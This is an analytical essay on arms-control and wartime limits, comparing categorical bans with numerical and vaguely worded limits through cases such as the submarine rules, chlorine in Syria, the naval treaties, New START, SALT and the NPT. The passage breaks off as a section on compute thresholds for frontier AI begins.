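A 1936 protocol, which Germany had accepted, normally barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. Germany had tried to follow a similar rule for part of the First World War. The rule was hard to follow because, as Lamberth and Scharre explain, a submarine that surfaced to give warning was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, against Hitler's orders. Over the following months Germany relaxed the rule for one area and type of ship after another, and in August 1940 it declared that it would sink any ship in the waters around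 Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The limit on bombing lasted a little longer. A 1907 Hague convention had prohibited attacks on "undefended" towns, on the mistaken assumption that a defended town could protect itself from aircraft. In September 1939 Britain and Germany told President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians. In Lamberth and Scharre's account, restraint collapsed after German crews strayed off course in August 1940 and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

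That account is a little too simple. German aircraft had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and Britain had been attacking industry in the Ruhr since May. But crews could hardly have kept to a rule about targets for long. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although both had large stocks. (The Nazi government murdered people with gas in its camps on an enormous scale.) The limit failed in Ethiopia, where Italy used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936, and in China, where Japan used gas, both against enemies that could not retaliate with gas.

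The simplest of the three limits survived and the two with conditions attached did not, which seems to support Schelling. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who compared the three in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), drew a different conclusion. In a later article he assessed how specific, long-standing and widely accepted each set of rules was. The submarine rules were the strongest by that measure, but they failed first. Legro attributed the difference to the cultures of the armed services. The German navy had trained its submarines to attack trade, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing, but neither country's army much wanted to fight with gas.

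Culture is hard to separate from military value, since a service tends to organise itself around weapons it finds useful. Legro's best evidence for the influence of culture is that British submarines mostly kept to the rules until the spring of 1940, months after German submarines had begun to break them. The British navy was devoted to battleships and in no hurry to use its submarines against merchant ships, which explains the delay better than retaliation or the wording of the protocol does.

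### Chlorine in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said he would change his approach to Syria's civil war if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". The category, chemical weapons, was clear, but "a whole bunch" left open how much use would cross the line. By June 2013 the American government had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more help to the rebels.

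On 21 August 2013 a much larger sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Obama threatened air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans making, holding and using such weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

Syria did not have to give up chlorine, which has many civilian uses, such as treating drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when somebody uses it as one. In April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left the country, helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on villages. International investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several such attacks. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group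 in Berlin, counted more than 300 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019, most of them with chlorine.

For four years the United States did not respond militarily to these chlorine attacks. President Obama said in 2015 that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, though using it in this way could be prohibited. When Syria used sarin again in April 2017, President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the airbase used in the attack. The United States did not launch strikes over a chlorine attack until April 2018, after one killed 43 people in the town of Douma.

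Syria's use of chlorine is probably the strongest case against Schelling's thesis. The ban on chemical weapons was categorical and nearly universal, and chlorine was the gas that had given chemical warfare its reputation at Ypres. Yet governments came to treat nerve agents as the serious offence and chlorine as a lesser one, so the Syrian government found a second line within the ban, between chlorine and nerve agents. Each chlorine attack also killed relatively few people, and a state that had declined to fight over hundreds of deaths was unlikely to fight over an attack that killed five.

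### Battleships by the ton

Numerical limits held up better in the naval treaties between the world wars than the thesis would suggest. In the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain each accepted a total limit of 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). Japan accepted 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no cruiser, a smaller type of warship, could exceed 10,000.

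The totals were somewhat salient in themselves, because the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed that everyone stop building and keep roughly their existing ratios. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but settled for 60. American codebreakers had read the cables in which Tokyo told its delegates they could accept 60.

To make the ships comparable, the treaty measured each one fully equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Nobody had a right to inspect, so each navy reported its own figures.

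| Ship | Country | Declared tons | Approximate actual tons | Excess over declared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Myōkō*, cruiser | Japan | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| *Gorizia*, cruiser | Italy | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
| *Admiral Hipper*, cruiser | Germany | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |
| *Littorio*, battleship | Italy | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
| *Bismarck*, battleship | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

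(Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but had accepted similar limits in agreements with Britain.)

Some of the excess was accidental, since designers add equipment as they go, but most of the larger overruns were deliberate. The United States had also stretched the rules, though openly, when it built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons under a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protecting existing ships. When the *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that she was well over the limit, but their government let the matter drop.

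So states did take small steps past these numbers, as Schelling would have expected, but the steps didn't add up to much. Two ships like the *Bismarck* were together 13,400 tons over the limit, less than half the weight of one legal battleship. The number of ships was a fairly bright line, though their weight was not, because a government could hide a few thousand tons inside a hull but could not easily hide an extra battleship, which takes years to build in a shipyard.

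The limit on total tonnage ended when Japan, which wanted equality with the other two large navies, gave notice in 1934 and left the treaty at the end of 1936. The following year it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their limit for each battleship to 45,000 tons, so the *Bismarck*'s true weight would have been legal for any of them by the time Germany finished it.

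The limits also changed what navies built. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but left their number unlimited until 1930, and the big navies promptly began building cruisers as close to the 10,000-ton limit as they could.

### The cap of 1,550 warheads

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the limit applied from February 2018 and was about 30 per cent below the previous one of 2,200. The figure was precise but partly artificial, because each heavy bomber counted as one warhead (Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*). A bomber can carry many, and the United States has an estimated 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers.

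In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty over Western support for Ukraine and refused inspections. President Putin nevertheless promised to respect the treaty's caps, as did the United States (Breaking Defense, 2026). The two governments also stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the State Department's finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, though the department saw no large-scale activity above the limits. American officials based these judgements on satellites and other intelligence.

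Exceeding the limit by a few warheads would have been an ideal first step in salami tactics. Estimates by the Federation of American Scientists suggest that Russia could have added about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. It apparently did neither before New START expired in February 2026.

Putin had offered to keep the caps for another year. President Trump called that "a good idea" but never formally replied, and on the day New START expired he said he wanted a better treaty, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

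Since the treaty ended, 1,550 has been at most a tacit limit, the kind Schelling thought a plain number could not easily sustain. The treaty made the number conspicuous, and both states can still point to it. But neither has inspectors or data to show that it is complying, and both can raise their totals quickly, though neither is known to have exceeded 1,550. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards new limits.

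### From a hundred warheads to none

Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty replaced a proposed limit with zero. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev provisionally agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and let each side keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 Soviet warheads. The treaty, which they signed that December, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them.

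If each side had kept a hundred warheads, it would also have needed missile crews, spare missiles and probably a factory. An inspector who came across a missile would have had to work out whether it was one of the permitted ones, and the lawful force would have given cover to a hidden one. Under a ban, a single missile proved a breach once the deadline for destroying them had passed. The United States accordingly dropped its demand to inspect suspected sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. (American officials had also begun to think about Soviet inspectors arriving at American factories.)

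The ban still needed a lot of inspection. American monitors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years because the factory made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one.

The ban also had numerical range limits, and it broke down in a dispute over one of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia eventually displayed the missile and gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres, just short of the forbidden range. The United States rejected this claim and left the treaty in August 2019.

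| Limit | Type of line | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gas shells (1899) | Category, by means of delivery | Germany went round it in 1915, and both sides later broke it |
| No use of gas in war (1925) | Category | Held in Europe in 1939–45, failed in Ethiopia and China |
| Submarine rules (1936) | Category with conditions | Failed within a year of war |
| No bombing of civilians (1939) | Category, by target | Failed within a year of war |
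| No chemical weapons in Syria | Category, partly by purpose | Most of the declared stock went, but chlorine attacks continued |
| Total battleship tonnage (1922) | Number | Largely held until Japan left in 1936 |
| Tonnage of each ship (1922) | Number | Several navies exceeded it, some by a fifth or more |
| No medium-range missiles (1987) | Category with numerical edges | Held for about two decades, then collapsed |
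| 1,550 warheads (2010) | Number | Held, or very nearly, until expiry |

### Compliance in 48 wars

Famous cases like these can mislead. The broadest study of the laws of war is by the political scientist James Morrow, who published it first in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and then at greater length. It covers the wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre count as 48.

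Each case in Morrow's data covers how one state treated one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and a team of assistants used histories and press reports to score how serious the violations were and how often they happened, then combined the two scores into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with enough evidence to judge, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none.

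Compliance varied more by issue than by anything else. Chemical and biological weapons had the best record, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners of war, with the treatment of civilians last. Morrow attributes this order to how easily individuals can break each rule on their own. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, but nobody can use gas unless commanders supply it. When soldiers commit many violations without orders, the enemy can't tell whether their government is trying to keep the rule, and retaliation spreads. This explanation of the record on gas doesn't rely on focal points, and it would apply equally to nuclear weapons.

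The two sides in a war also tended to behave alike. Their levels of compliance matched in more than half of cases and differed by more than one level in only 7 per cent. States rarely held back while their enemies committed frequent and serious violations. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations. On issues such as gas and bombing, where individuals have little scope to act on their own, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases when both had ratified and 37 per cent when neither had.

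Morrow expected bright lines to help because they let a government distinguish a deliberate breach from an accident. The statistics support this only modestly. States responded more strongly to clear violations than to unclear ones, unless both sides had ratified the treaty, in which case clarity made no difference. The test is weak because there were few unclear violations to compare.

The high score for chemical weapons also calls for some caution. Morrow assumed that any state could have acquired them and recorded full compliance wherever the specialist histories mention no use, so a small army that never considered using gas counts as fully compliant.

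Lamberth and Scharre draw on this study and their own cases to argue that complete bans have generally fared better in war than rules that permit some uses. Their main examples of rules that permit some uses are those on submarines and bombing. Morrow's ranking doesn't fit this argument well, because it places both conduct at sea and bombing above the treatment of prisoners. But the averages may be misleading, since a pair of states that hardly fought at sea can count as much as Britain and Germany in the Atlantic.

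They make an exception for the treaties between Washington and Moscow, which contained long and complicated limits and often worked. Only two governments had to agree, and the limits governed what they built in peacetime. The naval treaties extend the exception to five governments for about fourteen years. Peacetime seems to be the more important condition, because a government that finds a rival slightly over a limit on ships or warheads has months to complain, check and adjust without anyone dying in the meantime.

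### Other reasons why limits hold

Military value explains more of these outcomes than the type of line does. Submarines could starve Britain, and for several years bombers were almost its only way to hit Germany. Gas offered little to an army that had to cross the contaminated ground. But military value does not explain why Germany, even when it was losing, did not use its nerve agents, which its enemies lacked. German leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too, so fear of retaliation in kind probably mattered more.

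Fear of retaliation only restrains a state if both sides are exposed to roughly the same harm. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a commentary on the book that grew out of the study, Posner notes that a state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage even if its enemy then breaks it too. The submarine rules disadvantaged Germany, which depended much less on merchant shipping than Britain did. Ethiopia and the Syrian villages had no means of retaliating.

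Accidents did the most damage where forces could not reliably obey the rule, as with bombing at night. Gas was also released by accident in December 1943, when German aircraft sank an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas killed dozens of people but did not start a gas war. However, the Allies soon established that the gas was their own, so the incident is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a stray German gas shell.

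Inspection mattered greatly to the INF Treaty, but it can't explain why armies didn't use gas in Europe during the Second World War, or why the limits on battleship totals held when nobody inspected them. New START's cap lasted several years after its inspections stopped.

It is harder to add parties to a cap than to a ban. A cap has to give each state a share, so every new party reopens the argument about shares. Japan left the naval treaties because it would no longer accept a smaller navy. Today American officials want limits that include China, and China replies that the United States and Russia, with far larger arsenals, must make cuts first. A ban gives every state the same allowance, so another state can join without anyone's share being recalculated. This advantage of categorical lines helps states reach an agreement more than it helps them keep to it.

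### Banning what states need least

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because governments choose which limits to accept. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. New START fits this description fairly well. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries planned their new forces assuming the caps would stay.

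A weapon's value to states also affects whether they ban it completely or only restrict it. At the Washington conference Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France, which saw them as a cheap defence for a weaker navy, refused, and the governments instead wrote rules for how submarines could be used. Ten years later, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, Britain was ready to discuss a ban on bombing but wanted an exception for policing remote regions of its empire. In both cases the weapon was too valuable to give up, so it received a qualified rule, which its value later helped to destroy. Complete bans therefore have a better record partly because states chose them for weapons they were willing to give up.

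The opposite bias may affect numerical limits, since states use them for weapons they want to keep. Battleships were the most prized weapons of their day, and no great power would have considered abolishing them, so the naval totals did well to last as long as they did.

A fair test would change the line while keeping the weapon and the governments the same. The INF negotiations came close in 1987, when the two governments moved from a proposed limit of a hundred warheads to zero within a year. The change immediately simplified inspection, but it can't show whether zero held better than a hundred would have, because the governments never put the higher limit into effect.

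## Deliberately vague wording: what it gains and what it costs

Arms control negotiators often can't agree on what to count, let alone how many to allow. Sometimes they sign anyway, using a word that each side can read in its own way. Diplomats call this deliberate vagueness "constructive ambiguity", a phrase usually credited to Kissinger.

Vague wording can also result from carelessness, without winning anyone's agreement. In 1991 a UN meeting in Paris wrote guidelines for national human rights agencies in three days. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) reports that the guidelines left out or played down features common in Latin America because few people at the meeting knew about them. Even careful drafters leave some vagueness, as in Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park, because they cannot foresee every case.

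A government can also set a clear limit without telling rivals what it will do if they cross it. The United States, for example, has long declined to say whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. This differs from constructive ambiguity, which leaves both sides unsure of the rule itself.

### Signing now and arguing later

Troitskiy argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough?* that vague wording can make it easier to end a negotiation constructively, and gives the 2015 Iran deal as one of his cases. Each government can tell its parliament that its own reading is correct. The disagreement remains, but the governments don't have to settle it until someone must judge whether a particular act is a breach.

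An invented example shows when vague wording is worth accepting. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to a government, for up to twenty years. Negotiators have a 30 per cent chance of settling on a precise text, which would last the full twenty years, so holding out for precision is worth 60 on average. Both sides would sign a vague text at once, but each year there is some chance of a disputed case, which would end the agreement and leave the government 20 worse off.

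| Chance each year of a disputed case | Average value of the vague text |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 109 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 20% | 20 |

The two choices are about equal when the disputed case has a one in ten chance of arising. The example treats that case as random. This understates the risk, because a government that expects to gain from the dispute can bring it about.

Ambiguity may also favour whoever is stronger or better informed. *Against clarity again with some Stebbing*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, discusses this risk in the work of Pehar, who nevertheless defends constructive ambiguity as a diplomatic tool. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* recommends ambiguity only when all sides knowingly accept it.

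### What counts as "manufacture"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture" them but does not define the word. When asked during the talks what it covered, American negotiators said they could not define it fully because there were too many possible situations. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, repeated their answer to the Senate in July 1968, and *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009) reprints it.

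Foster mainly judged an activity by its purpose. Facts showing that it was meant to produce a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". Such activities included building a prototype or making parts that "could only have relevance" to a bomb. If inspectors had access, a state could enrich uranium, stockpile bomb-usable material for a peaceful programme and study plutonium metal. Inspection would help to allay suspicion, but it would not settle whether an activity was lawful.

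Some governments wanted an even more generous reading. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes a May 1968 speech in which the Dutch delegate asked for a "clear presumption" that nuclear assistance would not go into weapons. The analyst Samir Tata writes in the Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* (2026) that West Germany and Japan attached the American interpretation to their acceptance of the treaty, and that the Soviet Union did not object. Both countries had the industry to build bombs, so their membership was a large gain, and a stricter definition might have kept them out.

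(The treaty is also unclear about whether the United States may station nuclear bombs in allied countries for their pilots to drop in a war. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) calls the legality of this an intractable problem.)

The meaning of "manufacture" came to matter most for Iran. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran was breaking Article II. It cited Foster's test and inferred Iran's purpose from years of secrecy, hidden purchasing networks and the lack of a reasonable economic case for the programme. In 2007 American intelligence judged that Iran's military had been working to develop nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003. In 2015 the IAEA found that an organisation suitable for coordinating such work had existed in Iran.

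None of this produced a ruling on Article II. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) still calls it unclear whether Iran has violated the treaty, which sets up no body or procedure for deciding that question.

Experts also disagree about Foster's test. Christopher Ford, in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* (New Paradigms Forum), considers purpose critical because so much nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses. James Acton, in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), thinks nobody can determine peaceful intent in practice. Purpose is hard to ignore when the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but Ford's argument doesn't give governments a way to agree on what Iran intended.

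The vague wording did less practical harm than one might expect, because Iran had also broken its safeguards agreement, the detailed contract that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material, and the UN Security Council acted on that. The 2026 memorandum between Iran and the United States has a similar gap. Iran promises in it not to "procure or develop" nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). "Develop" may cover earlier work than "manufacture" does, but somebody will still have to decide which research counts.

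### The light missile that doubled in weight

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I). One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers for five years. American officials worried most about the biggest Soviet missiles, which could carry the most warheads, so Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones (text reprinted by the National Academies).

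The agreement did not define "heavy". The American delegation had sought a definition, but the Soviet delegation refused, so the Americans said in a unilateral statement that they would count as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* prints the unilateral statements alongside those both sides accepted. That June, Kissinger assured members of Congress that the Soviet Union could not replace a light missile with anything larger than the heaviest existing light one.

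Soviet designers had been working on such a replacement since 1970. They began flight tests of the SS-19 in 1973, and the armed forces soon began putting it into SS-11 silos. It weighed about 105 tonnes, roughly twice as much as the SS-11, and carried up to six separately aimed warheads, compared with one on the original SS-11. American officials raised the matter in 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for such complaints, but they could not show a breach of a definition that the Soviet Union had never accepted.

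A second rule had a number in it and was still unclear. The two sides had agreed that the dimensions of a silo, the underground tube that holds a missile, could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They did not settle whether that meant one dimension or both. The volume of a cylinder depends on its depth and the square of its diameter, so the choice matters a lot:

- 15 per cent more depth adds 15 per cent to the volume.
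- 15 per cent more diameter adds 32 per cent, since 1.15² is about 1.32.
- 15 per cent more of both adds 52 per cent, since 1.15³ is about 1.52.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 settled both questions. The American Presidency Project's text, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, caps the growth in volume at 32 per cent, whichever dimension grows. It also defines a heavy ICBM as one that exceeds the heaviest light ICBM already deployed, either in launch weight or in the weight it can deliver. By then the heaviest light ICBM was the SS-19, so the missile that American officials had complained about became the standard for "light". The text published by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the negotiators kept the word "modern" for submarine missiles but added an agreed definition, based on the submarines that carry the missiles and a cut-off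 date of 1965.

The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the undefined terms in SALT I were deliberate, because they served Soviet strategic interests. That seems right about the term "heavy". But the United States also gained from signing, because only the Soviet Union was adding launchers in 1972, and a longer fight over the definition would have delayed the freeze.

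Another unilateral American statement fared better. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the American delegation said it would consider ICBMs on mobile launchers inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet Union is not known to have deployed any during the agreement's five years. This would fit Schelling's thesis, since a mobile launcher differs in kind from a silo, but technical trouble with the first Soviet mobile ICBM may explain it just as well.

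### A satellite or a missile

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced, in separate statements, what became known as the Leap Day understanding. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon site, and let inspectors return. The United States would provide 240,000 tonnes of food. Sixteen days later North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite in April to mark the centenary of its founder Kim Il Sung's birth.

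American officials said they had warned North Korea during the talks that a satellite launch would end the deal. North Korea maintained that a satellite launch was not a missile launch. A satellite launcher and a long-range missile need much the same engines, stages and guidance, although a missile also needs a warhead that can survive re-entry. India had similarly distinguished a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb.

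North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April, and it broke up within minutes. The United States had already suspended the food aid, and the inspectors never went. North Korea put a satellite into orbit that December and tested a nuclear device two months later.

The negotiators could have borrowed clearer wording from the Security Council, which in 2009 had forbidden North Korea to conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology", a phrase that covers satellite launches. North Korea would probably have refused to repeat that in a bilateral deal, and there might then have been no announcement in February. Not much would have been lost, because the understanding collapsed before either side had delivered anything substantial. The failure also made it harder for American officials to argue for another deal.

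The Americans had raised satellites in the talks, so they evidently knew about the gap. It is less clear whether they left it open on purpose or believed that a spoken warning had closed it. Either way, the disputed case was imminent, because North Korea had been preparing for the centenary for years.

### Judging a breach of a vague rule

Inspectors can only check compliance with a rule if it specifies something they can measure. Linos and Pegram compare a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical with a duty to destroy "substantial quantities" of it. A state that destroys only 500 tons has plainly broken the first rule, but people could argue for years about whether it has broken the second.

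Inspectors mostly check compliance with Article II indirectly, by tracking nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2005 that the agency's job was to make sure that states declared all their nuclear material, and that it had no mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization". In a report the following year, he called its authority over weapons work "limited" unless there was some link to that material. A team designing a bomb on computers could therefore be breaking Article II without doing anything that inspectors had clear authority to investigate.

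A government suspected of breaking a vague rule only has to give other governments a respectable reason not to act, even if its reading of the rule doesn't persuade everyone. Some of them will want such a reason because they trade with that government or dislike its accuser. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* quotes Pierre Goldschmidt's warning about states that exploit both "ambiguity in the rules and rifts in the international community."

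The North Korean launch shows how much the wording can matter to third parties. People could dispute whether the launch breached the Leap Day understanding, but hardly whether it breached the Security Council's own 2009 resolution, and within three days all fifteen Council members, including China, jointly condemned it. China might have condemned it under vaguer wording too, but it would have had an easy excuse not to.

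### Filling in the meaning later

Defenders of vague wording reply that a rule can become more precise as governments use it. Arms Control Wonk cites the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who reported that nobody had challenged Foster's criteria for "manufacture". The nuclear powers also used public statements to give a meaning to "nuclear explosion", which the test ban treaty leaves undefined. But governments can accept criteria in general and still disagree when they apply them, as they did over Iran. With the SS-19, the rule became precise only after the Soviet Union had deployed the missile, and on Soviet terms.

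An independent court could settle the meaning of a vague term sooner. Koremenos (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, reports that less precise agreements more often give an international body authority to resolve disputes, so drafters seem to know that vague wording needs an outside interpreter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "manufacture" and gives no court the authority to interpret it.

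The other reply is to pair a vague treaty with exact technical rules, which has worked better. The Security Council could act against Iran because the safeguards agreement listed what a state must report, and Iran had failed to report imported uranium, enrichment experiments and whole facilities. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of that agreement, without having to decide what "manufacture" means.

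Exact rules don't end every argument, though. When Iran stopped following one, everyone could see which rule it was, but they still disagreed about how serious that was. Under an older rule, Iran had to send the IAEA the design of a new nuclear plant 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In 2003 it agreed to send the design as soon as it decided to build. In March 2007 it announced that it was going back to the older rule, although the safeguards agreement did not let it make that change alone. Kerr reports that the agency's legal adviser called Iran's later conduct "inconsistent with" its obligations, but found it hard to conclude that the decision in itself breached the agreement.

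### Clear demands and vague threats over Cuba

Altman used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case study in his dissertation. In 2021 he published a closer study of eleven red lines from the crisis, based on declassified documents. He found that governments often combined a clear demand with a vague threat.

On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy listed things that the Soviet Union must not have in Cuba, including military bases, an organised combat force and "offensive ground-to-ground missiles". If it had them, he said, "the gravest issues would arise". A Soviet leader could tell fairly well what Kennedy was forbidding, but not whether he would respond with a protest, a blockade or an invasion.

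Combining a clear demand with a vague threat makes the other side less likely to cross the line by mistake and leaves it less room to claim that it hasn't crossed it. The government that made the threat can also choose its response later, without having promised a war it may not want. The word "offensive" was a weak spot because Soviet officials insisted that the weapons in Cuba were there for defence, whereas "ground-to-ground missiles" was much harder to explain away.

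Kennedy's statement did not keep the missiles out. Soviet ships were already on their way when he made it, and about 41,000 Soviet troops also went to Cuba, although he had warned against combat forces too. So the crisis is not evidence that a clear demand will deter. Altman also finds that, for a short period after a breach, the violator fears retaliation. If the government that drew the line acts quickly, it can offer not to retaliate in exchange for concessions.

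He also cites suggestive figures from a study of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000. Governments made specific demands in 74 per cent of sanctions threats, and those threats succeeded more often than the others. They specified the consequences in only 47 per cent. This doesn't prove that clarity caused the success, because governments may spell out their demands when they already expect to get them.

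Altman argues for clear demands only where the line is not already obvious. This fits Schelling's account of salience, in which "no nuclear weapons" needs little explanation. Kennedy had to list what he meant because no natural line separated the Soviet weapons he would tolerate in Cuba from the ones he would not.

### "Shall" and "may"

Governments usually save firm wording for promises they expect to keep, so it is hard to test whether the wording itself changes what they do. Linos and Pegram looked for a text whose wording states had little chance to choose, and found the Paris Principles of 1991, the guidelines for human rights agencies.

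About fifty people from 35 countries attended the meeting, and few of them represented governments. A working group of four wrote the draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993.

The researchers recorded whether agencies in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards, such as the power to start an investigation. The Principles recommended eight of these firmly, mostly with "shall", and nine flexibly, mostly with "may", and omitted five. The firm recommendations were no less controversial at the meeting than the flexible ones, and experts later rated them about equally hard to carry out, so the drafters do not seem to have reserved firm wording for the easier safeguards.

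The table gives the researchers' estimates of how likely an agency was to have each kind of safeguard, depending on when its country set it up.

| Wording and type of government | Before the Principles | After the Principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

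Authoritarian governments adopted more of the firm recommendations and fewer of the flexible ones. Linos and Pegram suggest that these governments wanted credit for following the Principles without creating a strong watchdog, so they focused on the recommendations where critics could most easily check compliance. In Chile, which had emerged from a dictatorship in 1990, a minister defended not giving the agency the power to receive individual complaints by pointing out that the Principles did not require it. Nearly every other such agency in Latin America had that power.

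The comparison over time is the weaker evidence, because different countries set up agencies in each period. Among agencies created after 1991, where that problem doesn't arise, firm wording still made a large difference. The estimated chance of adoption was 74 per cent for a firmly recommended safeguard and 55 per cent for one the Principles omitted. Flexible wording had no detectable effect.

These findings should be applied to weapons with some care. The study groups optional tasks with vague terms, but saying a state "may" do something is different from leaving "heavy" undefined. Nobody in Paris chose flexible words to win over a reluctant government, so the study mainly measures the drawbacks of flexibility. Linos and Pegram did find tentative signs of a benefit, since Pakistan, Iran and China might have set up agencies sooner if the firm recommendations had been looser. Rivals also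 watch each other's weapons far more closely than they watch each other's human rights agencies. In Morrow's study of war, clarity made no difference once both sides had ratified a treaty.

Even so, the result should worry negotiators who see a vague clause as a small step in the right direction. A government with hostile neighbours might keep exactly to a limit on launchers and put its effort into whatever the agreement left undefined. The Soviet Union did something close to this with the SS-19.

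### When vagueness is worth its price

Vague wording is a reasonable choice when the alternative is no agreement and the disputed case is unlikely to come up soon. "Manufacture" met both conditions in 1968, when few of the signatories were close to building a bomb. The Leap Day understanding clearly did not meet the second, since the disputed case, a satellite launch, came up within weeks.

It also matters whether either side is already preparing to use the gap. Before accepting an undefined word, a negotiator can ask what the other side's engineers are working on. American officials could suspect from the Soviet refusal to define "heavy" that Moscow had a larger missile in mind, even without knowing the SS-19's exact design.

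Vague wording is safer if inspectors have an exact rule for something closely related, as they do with nuclear material, or if some body can settle the meaning before one side has built what the other fears. Presidents Biden and Xi had neither when they agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was easy to make but would be hard to enforce. Vague wording is poorly suited to limiting something that a state badly wants and can build quickly, because the dispute will probably come early and the builder will have the advantage.

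## Numerical thresholds for AI and how they lose their meaning

The governments that passed the first laws on frontier AI models mostly set thresholds in training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, instead of using vague words such as "powerful". A company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so it knows whether the law will apply.

| Rule | Date | Operations | What passing the figure triggers |
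| --- | --- | --- | --- |
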